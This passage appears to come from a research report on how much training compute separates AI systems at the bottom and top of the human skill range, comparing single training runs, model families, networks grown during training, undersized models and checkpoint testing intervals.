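Networks that grow during training can follow the frontier within one run. Shen and colleagues enlarge a language model by doubling the width of its layers, which roughly quadruples its parameters, or by inserting new layers that at first pass their input through unchanged. They also enlarge the optimizer's stored record of recent updates, and set the learning rate to the value a large model trained from scratch would have at the same loss. The enlarged network then improves at the same rate as that large model, having used less compute to reach that loss.

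A tiny saving in compute can change the width a lot. In the worked example, suppose the developer trains a 1,000-parameter network to the bottom of the range, then enlarges it to 64,000 parameters and continues along the larger network's curve. This saves about 1.1 × 10^7 of 4.1 × 10^9 units of compute, or 0.3%, but the run reaches the bottom after 10^6 units instead of 1.2 × 10^7. Its width therefore rises from 2.5 to 3.6 OOMs, the same as the family width.

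Networks that grow during training can also do better than the frontier for networks of fixed shape. Anagnostidis and colleagues switch settings during training, always choosing the one that gives the most improvement for the next unit of compute. One of their image models needed about half as much compute as the best fixed models. If growth saves half the compute at the top of the human range and nothing at the bottom, the width is 0.3 OOM smaller than the family width for fixed networks.

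Developers often keep models small so that they are cheap to run. A model smaller than the compute-optimal size needs more training compute to reach the same skill. In the worked example, a network a quarter of the compute-optimal size for the top of the range takes 3.6 times as much training compute to reach the top, an excess of 0.55 OOM. If the developer shrinks every model by the same factor, the excess is the same at both ends of the range and the family width still applies. If it releases a compute-optimal model at the bottom and a quarter-sized one at the top, the gap in training compute between them is 0.55 OOM larger than the family width. If the quarter-sized model is at the bottom and the compute-optimal one is at the top, the gap is 0.55 OOM smaller than the family width.

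A developer that enters a new domain with a large budget may skip the human range. Greenblatt guesses that the best Go program someone could now train with 10^25 FLOP would be 3 to 8 OOMs of effective compute above the point where programs start to beat the best human. AlphaGo Zero's run supports the lower end of that guess. It had used about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP when it reached 4,000 Elo, so 10^25 FLOP is 2.8 OOMs more even with no improvement in methods.

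For such a developer, how far its budget exceeds the top of the range matters more than either width. Its first finished model will be superhuman whether the range is 0.4 or 2 OOMs wide. Checkpoints will still pass through the range if the network starts from random play, but a network that has already learned related skills may begin training in the new domain partway up the range or above it.

### Choosing a width

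The errors in the table apply if the single-run width is narrower than the width for a family of compute-optimal models. It is narrower unless the network is much too small for the top of the range.

| Developer's situation | Width to use | Likely error from using the other width |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a series of new models | Family width, in effective compute | Expects too few releases within the human range; 2.5 OOMs instead of 3.6 in the worked example |
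| Watching one large run that is already under way | Single-run width for that network and schedule | Expects the run to take too long to pass the best human |
| Continuing RL on an existing model | Single-run width, in RL compute | Overestimates the extra training needed while the network is still large enough |
| Deciding how often to test checkpoints | Smallest plausible single-run width | Spaces tests too far apart; at every 4x, a range of 0.43 OOM can fall between two of them |
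| Enlarging the network during training | Family width, minus any saving from growth | Underestimates the compute between the two levels, by 1.1 OOMs in the worked example |
| Keeping models small so that they are cheap to run | Family width, plus any increase in excess compute from bottom to top | Underestimates the compute that the next releases need |
| Entering a domain with a budget already above the human range | Neither for releases; single-run width for checkpoints | Expects releases of human ability that never appear |
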